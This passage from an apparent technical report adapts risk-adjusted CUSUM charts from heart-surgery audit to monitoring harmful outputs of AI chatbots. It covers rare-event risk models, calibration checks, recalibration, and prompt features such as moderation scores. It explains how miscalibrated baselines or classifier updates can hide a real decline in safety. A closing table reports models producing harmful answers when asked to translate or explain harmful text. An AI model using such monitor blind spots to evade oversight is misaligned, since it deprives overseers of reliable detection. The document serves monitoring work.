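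When a chart signals in a factory, someone repairs the machine and restarts the chart at zero. A hospital can't be reset this way, so Lau and Gandy (2012), in *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts*, study a chart that never restarts. It keeps signalling while it is above the limit, and a ceiling stops it from climbing so high that it takes a long time to fall after performance recovers. Rolling back a faulty AI model is more like repairing a machine, so a developer who does this can reasonably restart the chart at zero.

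### Seven years of heart surgery

Steiner and colleagues tried the method on 6,994 operations at one British centre from 1992 to 1998. Within 30 days, 461 patients (6.6%) had died. The team fitted a logistic regression on the Parsonnet score to the first two years of data, which covered 2,218 operations and 143 deaths, and then charted the other five years as if monitoring them live.

The paper gives the fitted formula as logit(p) = −3.68 + 0.77 × score, where logit means the logarithm of the odds. The 0.77 must be a misprint for 0.077. The paper gives a risk of 86% for the highest score, 71, which matches 0.077, while 0.77 would give a patient with a score of only 10 a risk of 98%. *Monitoring binary outcomes using risk-adjusted charts* (Gombay, Hussein and Steiner, 2011) gives 0.077 for the same data.

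With R = 2, the corrected formula gives these scores:

| Parsonnet score | Risk of death | Score for a death | Score for a survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | +0.67 | −0.024 |
| 18 | 9.2% | +0.61 | −0.088 |
| 50 | 54% | +0.26 | −0.43 |
| 71 | 86% | +0.07 | −0.62 |

The second row applies to the 72-year-old woman in the earlier example. Refitting cut her Parsonnet prediction from 18% to 9%, as the English audit group's correction did. A chart starting at zero would pass 4.5 after seven consecutive deaths among patients with a score of 0, or after 18 consecutive deaths among patients with a score of 50.

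The team ran a second chart to look for improvement, using R = 0.5 and plotting downwards with a limit of −4. Its main use is to show when the risk model predicts too many deaths and needs refitting.

Two sets of charts showed why adjusting for each patient's risk mattered. Trainee surgeons, charted as a group, lost 2.5% of their patients. An ordinary CUSUM, which treats all patients as equally risky, signalled around March 1995 that the trainees were doing better than their peers. One experienced surgeon's ordinary CUSUM signalled just before the end of 1994 that the surgeon was doing worse. Both signals disappeared once the scores were adjusted for risk, because the trainees had been given the easy cases and the experienced surgeon harder ones.

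The trainees' result is more reliable than the experienced surgeon's. To allow for error in the risk model, the team refitted it on 1,000 random resamples of the first two years of data and redrew the charts each time. The trainees' chart stayed inside its limits throughout the 5th-to-95th percentile range of the redrawn charts, but the upper edge of the experienced surgeon's range briefly crossed the limit in 1995.

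When a trainee's operation ran into serious difficulty, a senior surgeon took over, and the hospital recorded the case under the senior surgeon's name. No score taken before surgery can remove the distortion this causes. A developer who passes difficult conversations from one AI model to another midway would create the same problem.

### Why these weights find a decline sooner

Steiner and colleagues set two CUSUMs, one using likelihood-ratio scores and the other using O−E steps, to the same average run length of 9,600 patients under normal performance. When the odds of death doubled, the first took 215 patients on average to signal and the second took 485. Doubling the odds adds roughly 5 deaths per 100 operations with this hospital's patients, so there would have been about 13 more excess deaths before the slower chart signaled.

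Dividing each likelihood-ratio score by log R puts it on the O−E scale. For a patient with a 5% risk and R = 2, a death then adds 0.93 and a survival subtracts 0.07, compared with 0.95 and 0.05 on the O−E chart. In effect, the likelihood-ratio chart allows for 7% mortality, which is between the normal 5% and the worsened 9.5%. A normal surgeon's total therefore tends to fall back to the floor, while a worsened surgeon's total tends to climb. On the O−E chart, a normal surgeon's total doesn't tend to fall, so the designer has to set the limit much higher to avoid false alarms, and the chart takes longer to detect a real decline.

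By the same arithmetic, a surgeon whose mortality rose only from 5% to 6% would still be under the 7% allowance, so likelihood-ratio weights lose their advantage. Steiner and Woodall (2016) note in *Debate* that O−E scores do better when the change is very small.

Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, had proved that Page's chart, the CUSUM, minimizes the worst-case average delay in detecting a change when it uses likelihood-ratio scores. This holds among all rules that go at least a given average time before a false alarm. The worst case is the longest average delay across every moment at which the change could begin and every run of results that could come before it.

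The proof requires independent, identically distributed observations, as *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) also specifies. Patients differ in risk, so Steiner and Woodall claim exact optimality only when everyone has the same risk, and say the scores are probably close to optimal otherwise. That seems slightly too cautious, because the theorem also applies if each patient's risk is drawn at random from an unchanging case mix. The pairs of risk and outcome are then identically distributed, and the probability of drawing a particular risk cancels out of the likelihood ratio.

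It stops applying when the case mix drifts, as it normally does for AI requests. The statistician T. L. Lai proved a weaker result for observations that are not identically distributed. Under certain conditions, the CUSUM's delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become very rare. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) reviews this result.

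### Calculating the limit

No simple formula links h to the average run length, so Steiner and colleagues related the two using a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. This suits a CUSUM because its next value depends only on its current value and the next patient's score.

A small case can be worked by hand. Suppose every patient has a 26% risk. With R = 2, a death scores 0.462 and a survival −0.231, so in units of 0.231 the chart goes up two steps or down one. Put the limit at three steps. The chart can then sit at 0, 1 or 2 before it signals. Let m₀, m₁ and m₂ be the average number of further patients until a signal from each position:

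m₀ = 1 + 0.74 m₀ + 0.26 m₂

m₁ = 1 + 0.74 m₀

m₂ = 1 + 0.74 m₁

The 1 in each equation counts the next patient. From position 0, the chart stays at 0 if the patient survives and moves to 2 if the patient dies. From positions 1 and 2, a death ends the run. Solving the equations gives an average run from position 0 of m₀ = 12.3 patients. Doubling the odds of death raises the risk to 41% and shortens the average run to 6.1 patients. In practice, a designer raises the limit until the average run at the original risk is acceptably long.

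For the heart surgery chart, the team multiplied every score by 60 and rounded to a whole number, which put the limit of 4.5 at 270 steps. The case mix affects the probability of each move on the chart. Of the trainees' patients, 22% had a Parsonnet score of 0, with a 2.5% risk, so each new patient had a probability of 0.22 × 0.025 = 0.0055 of being in this group and moving the chart up 40 steps.

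A survival at the lowest risk should move the chart down by 1.46 steps, but rounding made that 1. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, repeated the calculation with up to 80,000 positions and a better rounding scheme, and checked it against 100 million simulated charts. The average run length was 7,388 patients, not 9,600, so a false alarm would occur about every seven years instead of every nine. The gap between 215 and 485 patients is so wide that the error hardly affects that comparison. Rounding would be a bigger problem for AI requests. A harmless answer to a request with a harm probability of 1 in 100,000 scores about −0.00001, which the original grid would round to zero, so the chart would never come down.

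The wait for a false alarm also varies widely around its average. Gombay and colleagues simulated 5,000 charts with a limit of 4.5 and normal performance. The mean wait was 6,967 patients, but half of the charts signalled within 4,824 patients and a quarter within 2,063. When the odds doubled after patient 3,000, 35% of the charts had already given a false alarm by then. The team proposed four tests that run for a fixed number of patients, with the chance of any false alarm set at 5%.

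The four tests were slower to detect a change, however. For the same change after patient 3,000, the CUSUMs that had not yet signalled took 183 more patients on average, while the four tests took between 946 and 1,081. Which is better depends on how much harm an unnecessary investigation does. A hospital that wrongly suspends a surgeon does lasting damage, whereas an AI developer who regrades a few thousand answers loses little, so the CUSUM looks better for most AI monitoring, despite its more frequent false alarms.

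*Assessing the effect of estimation error on risk adjusted CUSUM* reports that errors in the risk model also change the false-alarm rate, and suggests that users with little initial data might keep updating the risk model after monitoring begins. If the reference model is still available, an AI developer can collect more answers from it and refit the risk model only on the reference model's answers, so that a decline doesn't enter the baseline.

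### When the case mix moves

Risk adjustment corrects each patient's score, but it does not keep the false-alarm rate constant. The chart barely moves when a patient with a 2% risk of death survives, but it moves a lot for a high-risk patient, whether that patient survives or dies. A chart with riskier patients therefore moves faster, whether performance is good or bad.

Wittenberg measured the effect across more than 100,000 possible patient mixes, confirming earlier work that used a few. The average risk score mattered far more than the shape of the distribution. In the table, the third column shows what happens if the hospital keeps a limit of 4.54, which gives 7,500 patients between false alarms with its original mix. The last two columns reset the limit so that every group also has 7,500 patients between false alarms.

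| Patients | Average Parsonnet score | Run length at limit 4.54 | Limit for a run of 7,500 | Patients to detect doubled odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial low-risk group | 2.6 | 12,434 | 4.06 | 296 |
| Surgeon with the lowest-risk patients | 4.3 | 10,759 | 4.20 | 267 |
| Whole hospital, 1992–93 | 8.9 | 7,500 | 4.54 | 209 |
| Surgeon with the highest-risk patients | 12.5 | 6,063 | 4.75 | 179 |
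| Artificial high-risk group | 19.4 | 4,342 | 5.07 | 142 |

Year-to-year shifts in the hospital's patient mix changed its run length by at most 10%, so a single limit would have worked tolerably well for the hospital. The differences between surgeons were much larger.

Wittenberg also simulated a hospital that suddenly began to receive high-risk patients at patient 201. Its surgeons performed as before, but the chart signalled a decline at patient 349. Such a false alarm can happen, but it is unusual. With an average of 4,342 patients between false alarms, only about 3% of charts would signal within 150 patients of the switch. A new case mix makes false alarms more frequent, but far less frequent than they would be with an unadjusted count.

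Wittenberg recommends either charting the case mix alongside performance or using limits that move with it. Zhang and Woodall published a method for setting such limits in 2015. It simulates many charts of a normal surgeon treating the patients who have actually arrived, and sets the limit after each patient so that a fixed, small share of those charts would signal. A developer who has a probability of harm for every request has all the information needed to use this method.

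### The debate over which chart to show

In *Debate*, O'Neill, Wigmore and Harrison (2015), three surgeons in Edinburgh, argued for the O−E display over the likelihood-ratio chart because anyone can build one without special software and a surgeon can read it at a glance. They also questioned whether people should wait for statistical significance at all. They argued that a surgeon who sees the line moving in the wrong direction can reflect or retrain at once, and that waiting for a formal signal might lead to avoidable deaths or end a career that early help would have saved.

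They acknowledged that readers are tempted to take the line as a count of lives saved or lost, and that a run of good outcomes can hide a run of bad ones. They said a risk-adjusted CUSUM avoids the second problem, but thought it more complicated to construct.

Steiner and Woodall replied by running 10,000 simulated CUSUMs through each of the four scenarios the surgeons had used. They set R = 2 and chose limits that gave about 1,300 patients between false alarms. The table shows the share of charts beyond their limit at a given patient.

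| Scenario | At patient | O−E display | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% mortality, as expected | 200 | 3% | 3% |
| 2% mortality where 1% is expected | 25 | 8% | 1% |
| 2% mortality where 1% is expected | 200 | 21% | 32% |
| 10% mortality as expected, then six deaths in a row | 100 | 32% | 100% |
| 10% mortality, rising to 12.5% after patient 100 | 200 | 7% | 12% |

The most striking result, 100% against 32%, follows from arithmetic. A death at 10% risk scores 0.598, so six in a row add 3.59, which exceeds the limit of 3.4, and the chart must signal wherever it stood before. On the O−E display, where the line ends up after the six deaths depends on how far below zero the surgeon's earlier results had taken it.

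The O−E display did better early on when mortality was doubled from the first patient. That situation suits it best, because no credit has had time to build up. Neither chart was good at detecting the rise from 10% to 12.5%. Tuning the CUSUM to that exact change, with R of about 1.3, would have raised its detection rate only from 12% to 15%. The choice of R matters less than one might expect, and detecting small changes takes a great many cases with any chart.

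These patients all had the same risk within each scenario, so the simulations compared the charts' signalling rules but did not test risk adjustment. They also could not test the surgeons' point about early reflection, because it is about what people do when they look at a chart.

The two sides differed little in practice, since Steiner and Woodall stood by the earlier advice to show surgeons the O−E line and run a CUSUM in the background. *Application of Variable Life Adjusted Displays (VLAD) on Victorian Admitted Episodes Dataset*, a study of Australian hospital records, also suggests pairing the display with a tool such as a CUSUM, because the display may give little early warning, and how much it gives may depend on how many patients a hospital treats. Besides their own combined chart, Cordier and colleagues describe one with a V-shaped marker that moves along the O−E line and signals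 exactly when the CUSUM would.

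## 2001 to 2014: Fitting and checking the probability of rare events

Every weight on a CUSUM depends on a probability fitted to past cases, and rare events provide few cases to fit it to. The surgical risk model that Steiner and colleagues used was based on 2,218 operations, including 143 deaths. In 2,218 requests, the chatbot with 14.75 harmful outputs per 100,000 requests would produce an average of 0.33 harmful outputs. A grader would have to label about 970,000 answers to find 143 harmful ones, or 14.3 million to find 143 violations of a rule that the model breaks once in 100,000 requests. Researchers in statistics, political science and online advertising each contributed part of the solution.

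### Why ordinary fits go wrong when events are few

Logistic regression software normally uses maximum likelihood, which picks the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable. This can fail when there are few events. Suppose a guard model passes 10,000 requests as safe and a grader finds no harmful output among them. The best-fitting probability of harm for those requests is zero, so the coefficient goes to minus infinity. Even when the coefficients stay finite, they are slightly wrong on average in small samples.

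In 1993 the statistician David Firth proposed adding a term to the quantity that the software maximises:

penalised log-likelihood = log-likelihood + ½ log |I(β)|

Here I(β) is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely the data can determine the coefficients β, and the bars denote its determinant. The information is greatest when the predicted probabilities are near one half, so the extra term pulls predictions in that direction and stops them reaching zero. According to Firth's software page at the University of Warwick, the estimates are always finite and their bias shrinks with the square of the sample size. Ten times as much data therefore cuts the bias about a hundredfold, compared with tenfold for an ordinary fit.

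With a single yes-or-no risk factor, the method amounts to adding half a case to each of the four combinations of risk factor and outcome. The 10,000 requests then count as 10,001 requests with half a harmful output, a rate of 5 per 100,000.

However, those half cases distort the expected count. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with 100 low-risk cases, 5 of which had the event, and 5 high-risk cases, 1 of which did. An ordinary fit predicts rates of 5% and 20%, which imply 6 events in total, the number observed. Firth's method predicts 5.4% and 25%, which imply 6.7.

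At low rates, their equations imply that the predictions add up to about half an event too many for each coefficient, including the intercept (the constant term). A risk model with ten risk factors, fitted to 40 harmful outputs, would therefore predict about 45.5. The AI model's harm rate would have to rise by about 14% to match that baseline.

Puhr and colleagues offer two corrections. One keeps Firth's coefficients and refits only the intercept by ordinary maximum likelihood, which brings the total in the example back to 6. The other adds a variable that distinguishes the artificial half cases from real ones in the fit. The R Project's *logistf* package includes both. In *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, Allison asks whether there is any argument against always using Firth's penalty, since it takes almost no extra computing time. One argument against using it for a baseline is that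 it distorts the predicted total unless the developer also corrects for this.

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, brought the problem to political scientists who study wars. For a simplified model they give the approximate bias of the intercept, where n is the number of cases and p̄ the average probability:

bias ≈ (p̄ − 0.5) / (n p̄ (1 − p̄))

When p̄ is tiny, this is close to −1/(2np̄), where np̄ is the expected number of events. With 40 events the bias is −0.0125, which makes the odds about 1% too low. With five events the odds are about 10% too low. The bias depends on the number of events, so 40 harmful outputs among four million requests leave about as much bias as 40 deaths among a thousand patients.

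King and Zeng conclude that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events, although an ordinary fit with an intercept always predicts the right total number of events for the data it was fitted to. Both can be true because the intercept is on a logarithmic scale, so the log-odds can be too low on average while the expected count is right. For example, if a count is equally likely to be 3 or 7, its average is 5, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 4.6.

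They also recommend raising each probability further to allow for uncertainty in the coefficients. This gave the smallest typical error in their simulations, which used one explanatory variable. But when Puhr and colleagues ran simulations with ten variables, the adjustment was among the least accurate methods in almost every setting, and it overstated the total by up to 38.8%, twice as much as Firth's method.

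The second result deserves more weight for monitoring. King and Zeng allow that an unbiased version might be preferable when someone combines many small studies. An expected count adds up millions of predictions, so their random errors largely cancel but a shared bias does not.

A model that predicts the correct total can still be a poor baseline. Ridge regression, which shrinks every coefficient except the intercept towards zero, predicted individual probabilities most accurately in nearly all of Puhr's scenarios, and its total was correct. But it overestimated small probabilities and underestimated large ones, so its expected count would rise too little if users began sending riskier requests.

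### Keeping every event and a fraction of the rest

King and Zeng also showed that a researcher needs only a small part of the data. Their records of pairs of countries since the Second World War had 303,814 entries, of which 1,042 (0.34%) recorded a pair at war. The peaceful pairs add little information, so a researcher can keep all the wars and a small random sample of the rest. When collecting non-events takes money or effort, they advise, researchers seldom need more than two to five for each event.

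A model fitted to such a sample will predict far too many events, but the correction is exact. Let p be the true probability of a harmful output for some kind of request, and let w be the fraction of safe answers that the developer keeps. Among N such requests, Np harmful outputs all stay in the data, along with wN(1−p) safe answers. If the fitted probability in this sample is q, its odds are

q / (1 − q) = p / (w(1 − p))

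so the true odds are w times the fitted odds:

p / (1 − p) = wq / (1 − q)

Solving for p gives

p = q / (q + (1 − q)/w)

With w = 0.001, a fitted q of 0.1 becomes 0.1 / (0.1 + 900) = 0.000111, or about 1.1 in 10,000. Other values convert as follows:

| Fitted q | Corrected p, per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 99.9 |
| 0.9 | 892 |
| 0.99 | 9,008 |

In a logistic regression, the same correction adds log w to the intercept and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. King and Zeng give an equivalent formula that uses the share of events in the population and in the sample.

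In a million requests, the two-type chatbot gets 950,000 ordinary ones, which produce 47.5 harmful outputs, and 50,000 sensitive ones, which produce 100. Keeping every harmful output but only one safe answer in 1,000 leaves about 950 ordinary and 50 sensitive safe answers. The fitted probabilities of harm are then 47.5/997.5 = 0.048 and 100/149.9 = 0.667. The formula converts them back to the true rates, 0.00005 and 0.002. Without it, the baseline would be about 78,600 harmful outputs per million requests instead of 147.5.

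The correction is accurate only if w is accurate. If a developer samples safe answers with w = 0.001 and a clean-up script then deletes a fifth of them as duplicates, the real w is 0.0008. Still entering 0.001 will make nearly every probability 25% too high.

The sampling must also depend only on the outcome. King and Zeng's example is a study that takes liver cancer patients from a hospital and healthy people from the whole population. The patients differ from the others in having sought medical care, so seeking care will look like a cause of cancer in the model. A developer would make the same error by taking harmful outputs from user complaints and safe answers from random traffic, because some kinds of user complain more than others.

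The method also saves less work for AI than for wars, because historians already know which countries fought, while a developer has to grade an answer to learn that it is safe. It saves work only after grading, in computing the risk factors and training the model. That can still be a considerable saving if a risk factor requires running another language model on each request.

A developer can give each safe answer that was kept a weight of 1/w, here 1,000, during fitting instead of correcting the intercept afterward. King and Zeng prefer this when the formula may be wrong, although it uses the data slightly less efficiently and needs a different calculation for standard errors. Later checks on sampled data need the same weights, as *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* explains for medical studies.

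### Click prediction

Online advertising used probabilities of this kind on a large scale. Advertisers pay for responses such as clicks, so an advertising system has to estimate the chance of a click before it shows an ad. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes a system for more than 750 million daily users and over a million advertisers. The system combined logistic regression with decision trees, which sort cases into groups by applying a series of simple tests. The combination outperformed either method alone by more than 3%.

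Ullah and Zhang (2024) point out in *Labels in Extremes* that an advertiser needs the probability of a click, not just the right ranking, to work out how much an ad placement is worth. An advertising company gets its outcomes for free because its system records each click automatically, while an AI developer pays for each grade.

Probabilities from more flexible models still need to be checked. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) finds that when a classifier separates two classes by the widest possible margin, its calibration gets worse as one class gets rarer.

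### Three checks on the probabilities

The simplest check is to divide the observed total by the expected total (O/E) on graded answers that were not used to fit the model. The two totals usually match automatically on the fitting data, so a match there doesn't show that the predictions are accurate.

The calibration slope tests whether the predictions are too spread out or too bunched together. To find it, a developer fits a second logistic regression to the new outcomes:

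log-odds of a harmful output = a + b × predicted log-odds

The slope b should be 1. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, explain that a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, which often happens when a model is too complicated for the amount of data it was fitted to. They describe a heart disease model that had a slope of 0.63 when doctors in Innsbruck tried it on 4,888 new patients.

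A wrong slope makes the predicted total wrong when the case mix changes. Suppose the chatbot's baseline has the right total in a normal month but a slope of 0.8. It predicts that sensitive requests are 40 times as risky as ordinary ones, but the true ratio is 40^0.8, or about 19. The true rates are then 7.7 per 100,000 for ordinary requests and 148 for sensitive ones, while the baseline predicts 5 and 200. If the sensitive share doubles to 10%, the baseline predicts 24.5 harmful outputs per 100,000, but an unchanged model produces only 21.8, so a model that had become 12% more harmful would match the baseline and look normal.

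A slope of 1 doesn't prove that the probabilities are right, because doubling all the odds leaves the slope unchanged. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, found that 30 of 40 papers that used the slope still explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

The remaining check is to calculate O/E within each band of predicted risk. Bands on a log scale, each covering a tenfold range, separate requests with a predicted risk of 1 in 100,000 from those at 1 in 1,000. Ordinary bands, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, are useless here because almost every request would fall into the lowest. The table shows invented results for a million graded requests.

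| Predicted risk per 100,000 | Requests | Expected | Observed | O/E | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 600,000 | 3 | 6 | 2.00 | 0.73–4.35 |
| 1 to 10 | 300,000 | 12 | 15 | 1.25 | 0.70–2.06 |
| 10 to 100 | 90,000 | 36 | 34 | 0.94 | 0.65–1.32 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.63–1.25 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 91 | 91 | 1.00 | 0.81–1.23 |

The intervals come from the Poisson distribution, which describes how counts of rare, independent events vary by chance. Six observed events are compatible with a true average from 2.2 to 13.1, and dividing those limits by the 3 expected events gives 0.73 and 4.35.

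The predicted total matches the observed total exactly, but the ratios fall steadily from 2.00 to 0.90, as they would if the slope were below 1. This trend could also be due to chance, since every interval includes 1. EuroSCORE's overprediction for its safest patients could be detected only because that group was large enough to include 36 deaths.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends reporting O/E and the slope with confidence intervals, overall and for important subgroups. It advises against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, an older method that divides patients into arbitrary groups and yields a single p-value, because the p-value doesn't show the size or direction of the error. Log-scale bands do show how large the error is and where it lies, but they are also arbitrary groups, so a developer should fix their edges before looking at the outcomes.

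### Why average calibration error is no help

AI researchers often summarise calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the predictions into bins, take the absolute difference between the predicted and observed rates in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its number of cases. The error is zero when the predicted and observed rates match in every bin.

Suppose a baseline predicts a probability of zero for every request to the two-type chatbot. All the predictions fall into one bin, where the observed rate is 0.0001475, so the error is also 0.0001475. This baseline would treat every harmful output as unexpected, yet its error looks very low. A baseline that doubles every true probability has the same error on average. An error of 0.01 is 68 times the harm rate, even though it sounds small.

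Ullah and Zhang found the same problem in systems that choose a few labels for a document from thousands of candidates. Nearly every label is wrong for any given document. One classifier had an overall error of only 0.05, but its error on its five highest-ranked labels was 9.25. *TCE* (2023) reports a similar case with web page data, where several models had small calibration errors but none were well calibrated according to a measure based on statistical tests.

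Engineers at Meta use a better measure for rare events, described in *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025). They start with the surgeons' O−E line but sort the cases from lowest to highest predicted risk instead of by date. They then find the unbroken stretch with the largest difference between observed and expected events, and divide that difference by √Σp(1−p), the standard deviation of O−E over all the cases.

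For a well-calibrated model and a large sample, the result averages about 1.6. On a million requests to the two-type chatbot, the baseline with doubled probabilities predicts 295 harmful outputs, but about 147.5 occur. The result is at least 147.5/√295, or 8.6, which is clear evidence of a fault. For the baseline of zeros, the standard deviation is zero, so a single harmful output refutes it.

### How many answers to grade

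At a rate of 1 in 100,000, four million graded requests yield about 40 harmful outputs. The next table shows how precise the estimate of O/E is for different numbers of events, assuming the observed count equals the expected count.

| Harmful outputs | Requests at 1 per 100,000 | Requests at 200 per 100,000 | 95% interval for O/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million | 5,000 | 0.48–1.84 |
| 40 | 4 million | 20,000 | 0.71–1.36 |
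| 100 | 10 million | 50,000 | 0.81–1.22 |
| 200 | 20 million | 100,000 | 0.87–1.15 |
| 400 | 40 million | 200,000 | 0.90–1.10 |

Forty events are enough to detect that a band's predicted risk is wrong by a factor of two, but not by a fifth. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many requests.

Medical researchers usually ask for more events. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) suggests at least 100, and ideally 200, for testing a risk model, and *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites advice to have more than 250. These figures are for the whole test, so requiring them in every band would be stricter still.

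Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, argue that such rules are too crude and researchers should start from the precision they need. For a model that predicts whether covid patients will deteriorate, they aim for an interval 0.22 wide around O/E. About 43% of those patients deteriorate, so the standard formula gives a sample size of roughly 420. For an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per request, the same precision requires about 317 events, or almost 32 million requests.

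Graders find more harmful outputs on the same budget when they grade risky requests. In the two-type example, 20,000 sensitive requests produce 40 harmful outputs, as many as 800,000 ordinary requests do. A developer can therefore grade a larger share of the high-risk bands, as long as it weights the overall figures to match real traffic.

The estimates for the low-risk bands can then be less precise, but they still matter because ordinary requests contribute 4.75 of the chatbot's 14.75 expected harmful outputs. If their rate were estimated from 40 events, the true rate could be 36% higher, which would add 1.7 to the expected count, an error of about 12%. Whether that error is tolerable depends on how small a decline the chart has to detect.

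All these intervals are too narrow if a few users account for many of the harmful outputs.

### Recalibrating with 40 events

When a baseline fails these checks, the developer can often keep its ranking of requests and adjust only its probabilities. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) proves that such adjustments cannot make a model better at separating events from non-events.

The most cautious repair changes only the intercept, which multiplies all the odds by the same factor. The English audit group did almost the same thing by multiplying every Parsonnet prediction by 0.51. Suppose a baseline predicts 60 harmful outputs and 40 occur. The factor is 40/60, or 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.91. This estimate is imprecise, but it is good evidence that the old predictions were too high. Van Calster and colleagues also suggest starting with the intercept, and refitting the whole model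 only when the sample is relatively large.

The next option, Platt scaling, estimates the slope as well. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* gives formulas for the uncertainty of both numbers. At low rates they reduce to

standard error of the intercept ≈ 1/√events

standard error of the slope ≈ 1/√(events × V)

The first formula applies when the slope is fixed at 1. V is the variance of the predicted log-odds, with each request weighted by its risk. For the two-type chatbot, V is about 3, so 40 events give a standard error of 0.09 and a 95% interval of about ±0.18. That is precise enough to distinguish a slope of 0.63 from 1, but not a slope of 0.85. A baseline with less varied predictions would have a smaller V and so a wider interval.

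An error in the slope matters more when the risks span a wide range. If the true slope is 1 but the estimate is off by up to 0.18, the estimated ratio of sensitive to ordinary risk could be anywhere from 21 to 78 instead of 40. With 40 events, a developer would usually do better to correct only the intercept, unless the slope is clearly wrong. With 200 events, the interval for the slope narrows to about 0.08 either way, which makes correcting the slope much safer.

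Isotonic regression is more flexible because it assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. It fits a step function that maps scores to probabilities. Ullah and Zhang found that it could reduce calibration error almost to zero, but they measured the error on each document's highest-ranked labels, where correct labels are far more common. They also warn that it overfits small samples, for which Platt scaling is more suitable.

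With 40 harmful outputs, both ends of the staircase are unreliable. Every request that scores below the lowest-scoring harmful output gets a probability of zero. In the traffic from the table of risk bands, the safest 60% of requests account for 3 of every 91 expected events. A sample with 40 events would contain none from that band about 27% of the time, and isotonic regression would then assign zero risk to more than half of all traffic.

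If the highest-scoring request happens to have led to a harmful output, isotonic regression gives it a probability of 1. The next safe output for a request with that score would then subtract 0.69 from a CUSUM with R = 2, enough to cancel the increase from a harmful output on another request.

Tax and colleagues built a method that recalibrates many groups of cases at once, using decision trees to find the groups where predictions are off. When events are rare, a tree can split off a group that happens to contain none and push its probability towards zero. Requiring a minimum number of cases per group doesn't prevent this, since even 100,000 requests, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an event, contain only one expected event. Tax and colleagues instead require a minimum value of Σp(1−p) in each group, which is close to a minimum expected number of events when probabilities are low.

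With that safeguard, the method did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models in live tests at Meta. It also lowered the expected calibration error of 86% of more than 120 other models, though that measure can mislead when events are rare. A developer with only 40 harmful outputs has too few to divide among many groups, but they could apply the same minimum to each step of an isotonic fit. If each step had to contain at least 20 expected events, the fit could have at most two steps.

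## 2020 to 2026: Which features of a request predict a harmful output

Every feature in a risk model adds a coefficient to estimate, and a developer with 40 harmful outputs can estimate only a few coefficients well. A good feature predicts harm in ordinary traffic, is known before the monitored model answers, and doesn't depend on how that model behaves.

Much of the evidence comes from prompts that researchers wrote to be harmful. Such tests can show that a feature matters, but they can't be used to estimate its coefficient for ordinary traffic, where harm is much rarer.

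### How harmful the prompt looks

In 2020 Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues published RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings, each scored for toxicity by an automated classifier. Language models continue the openings and the classifier scores the continuations, so researchers can measure how strongly toxic prompts lead to toxic outputs. Models of that time continued whatever text they were given. Developers now train chatbots to refuse some requests, which weakens the link between the toxicity of the prompt and the toxicity of the answer but does not remove it.

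*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had shared publicly. For each conversation, it averaged the toxicity scores of the user's messages and, separately, those of the chatbot's answers. The rank correlation (0 means no relation, 1 means identical order) between the two averages was between 0.45 and 0.66 on every platform.

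Some of that correlation may come from the method. The same classifier scored the users' messages and the models' answers, so if it overrates toxicity in one language, it raises both averages for that language. The averages also cover whole conversations, so a user who swears in reply to a rude answer adds to the correlation even though the rude answer came first.

The link between flagged requests and flagged answers also differs between products. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 4.0% of user messages on Grok and 3.8% on Gemini, but 6.3% of Grok's answers and 3.7% of Gemini's. Users of the two services ask for different things, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a developer should fit the coefficient to its own reference model rather than use one fitted to another model.

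The same score can mean different things in different languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested in eleven languages whether five open moderation systems could separate hateful messages without slurs or swearing from harmless messages that resemble hate. PolyGuard, a guard model, had a discrimination of 0.87 in English but only 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi written in Latin letters, little better than guessing. In another family of guard models, a larger model did better than a small one in nine languages but barely better in those two.

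Calibration varied even more. One toxicity classifier gave harmless messages a typical score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. A baseline that applied a single formula to these scores in all languages would therefore predict far more harm if Portuguese speakers replaced French speakers, even if their requests were the same.

These tests used hate speech, not chatbot requests, and two of the three authors work for a company that sells moderation. A developer can still easily check for the problem by comparing scores on translations of the same harmless requests.

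A prompt score is probably the best single feature for a baseline, provided the developer fits a separate constant for each major language and uses the same version of the classifier throughout. An update that raised every score would raise the expected number of harmful outputs and hide a decline in safety.

### Task and topic

A score for the text in a request can miss what the user wants done with it. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, paired 1,357 harmful texts with nine ordinary tasks, such as translating or explaining the text, and gave every pair to nine models. Here are the shares of harmful answers for five of the tasks, with two of the models shown separately:

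| Task | Average of nine models | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 51.2% | 61.4% | 95.6% |
| Explanation | 35.2% | 39.9% | 77.2% |
| Extension | 26.8% | 33.2% | 43.3% |
| Dissemination | 14.5% | 17.3% | 20.1% |
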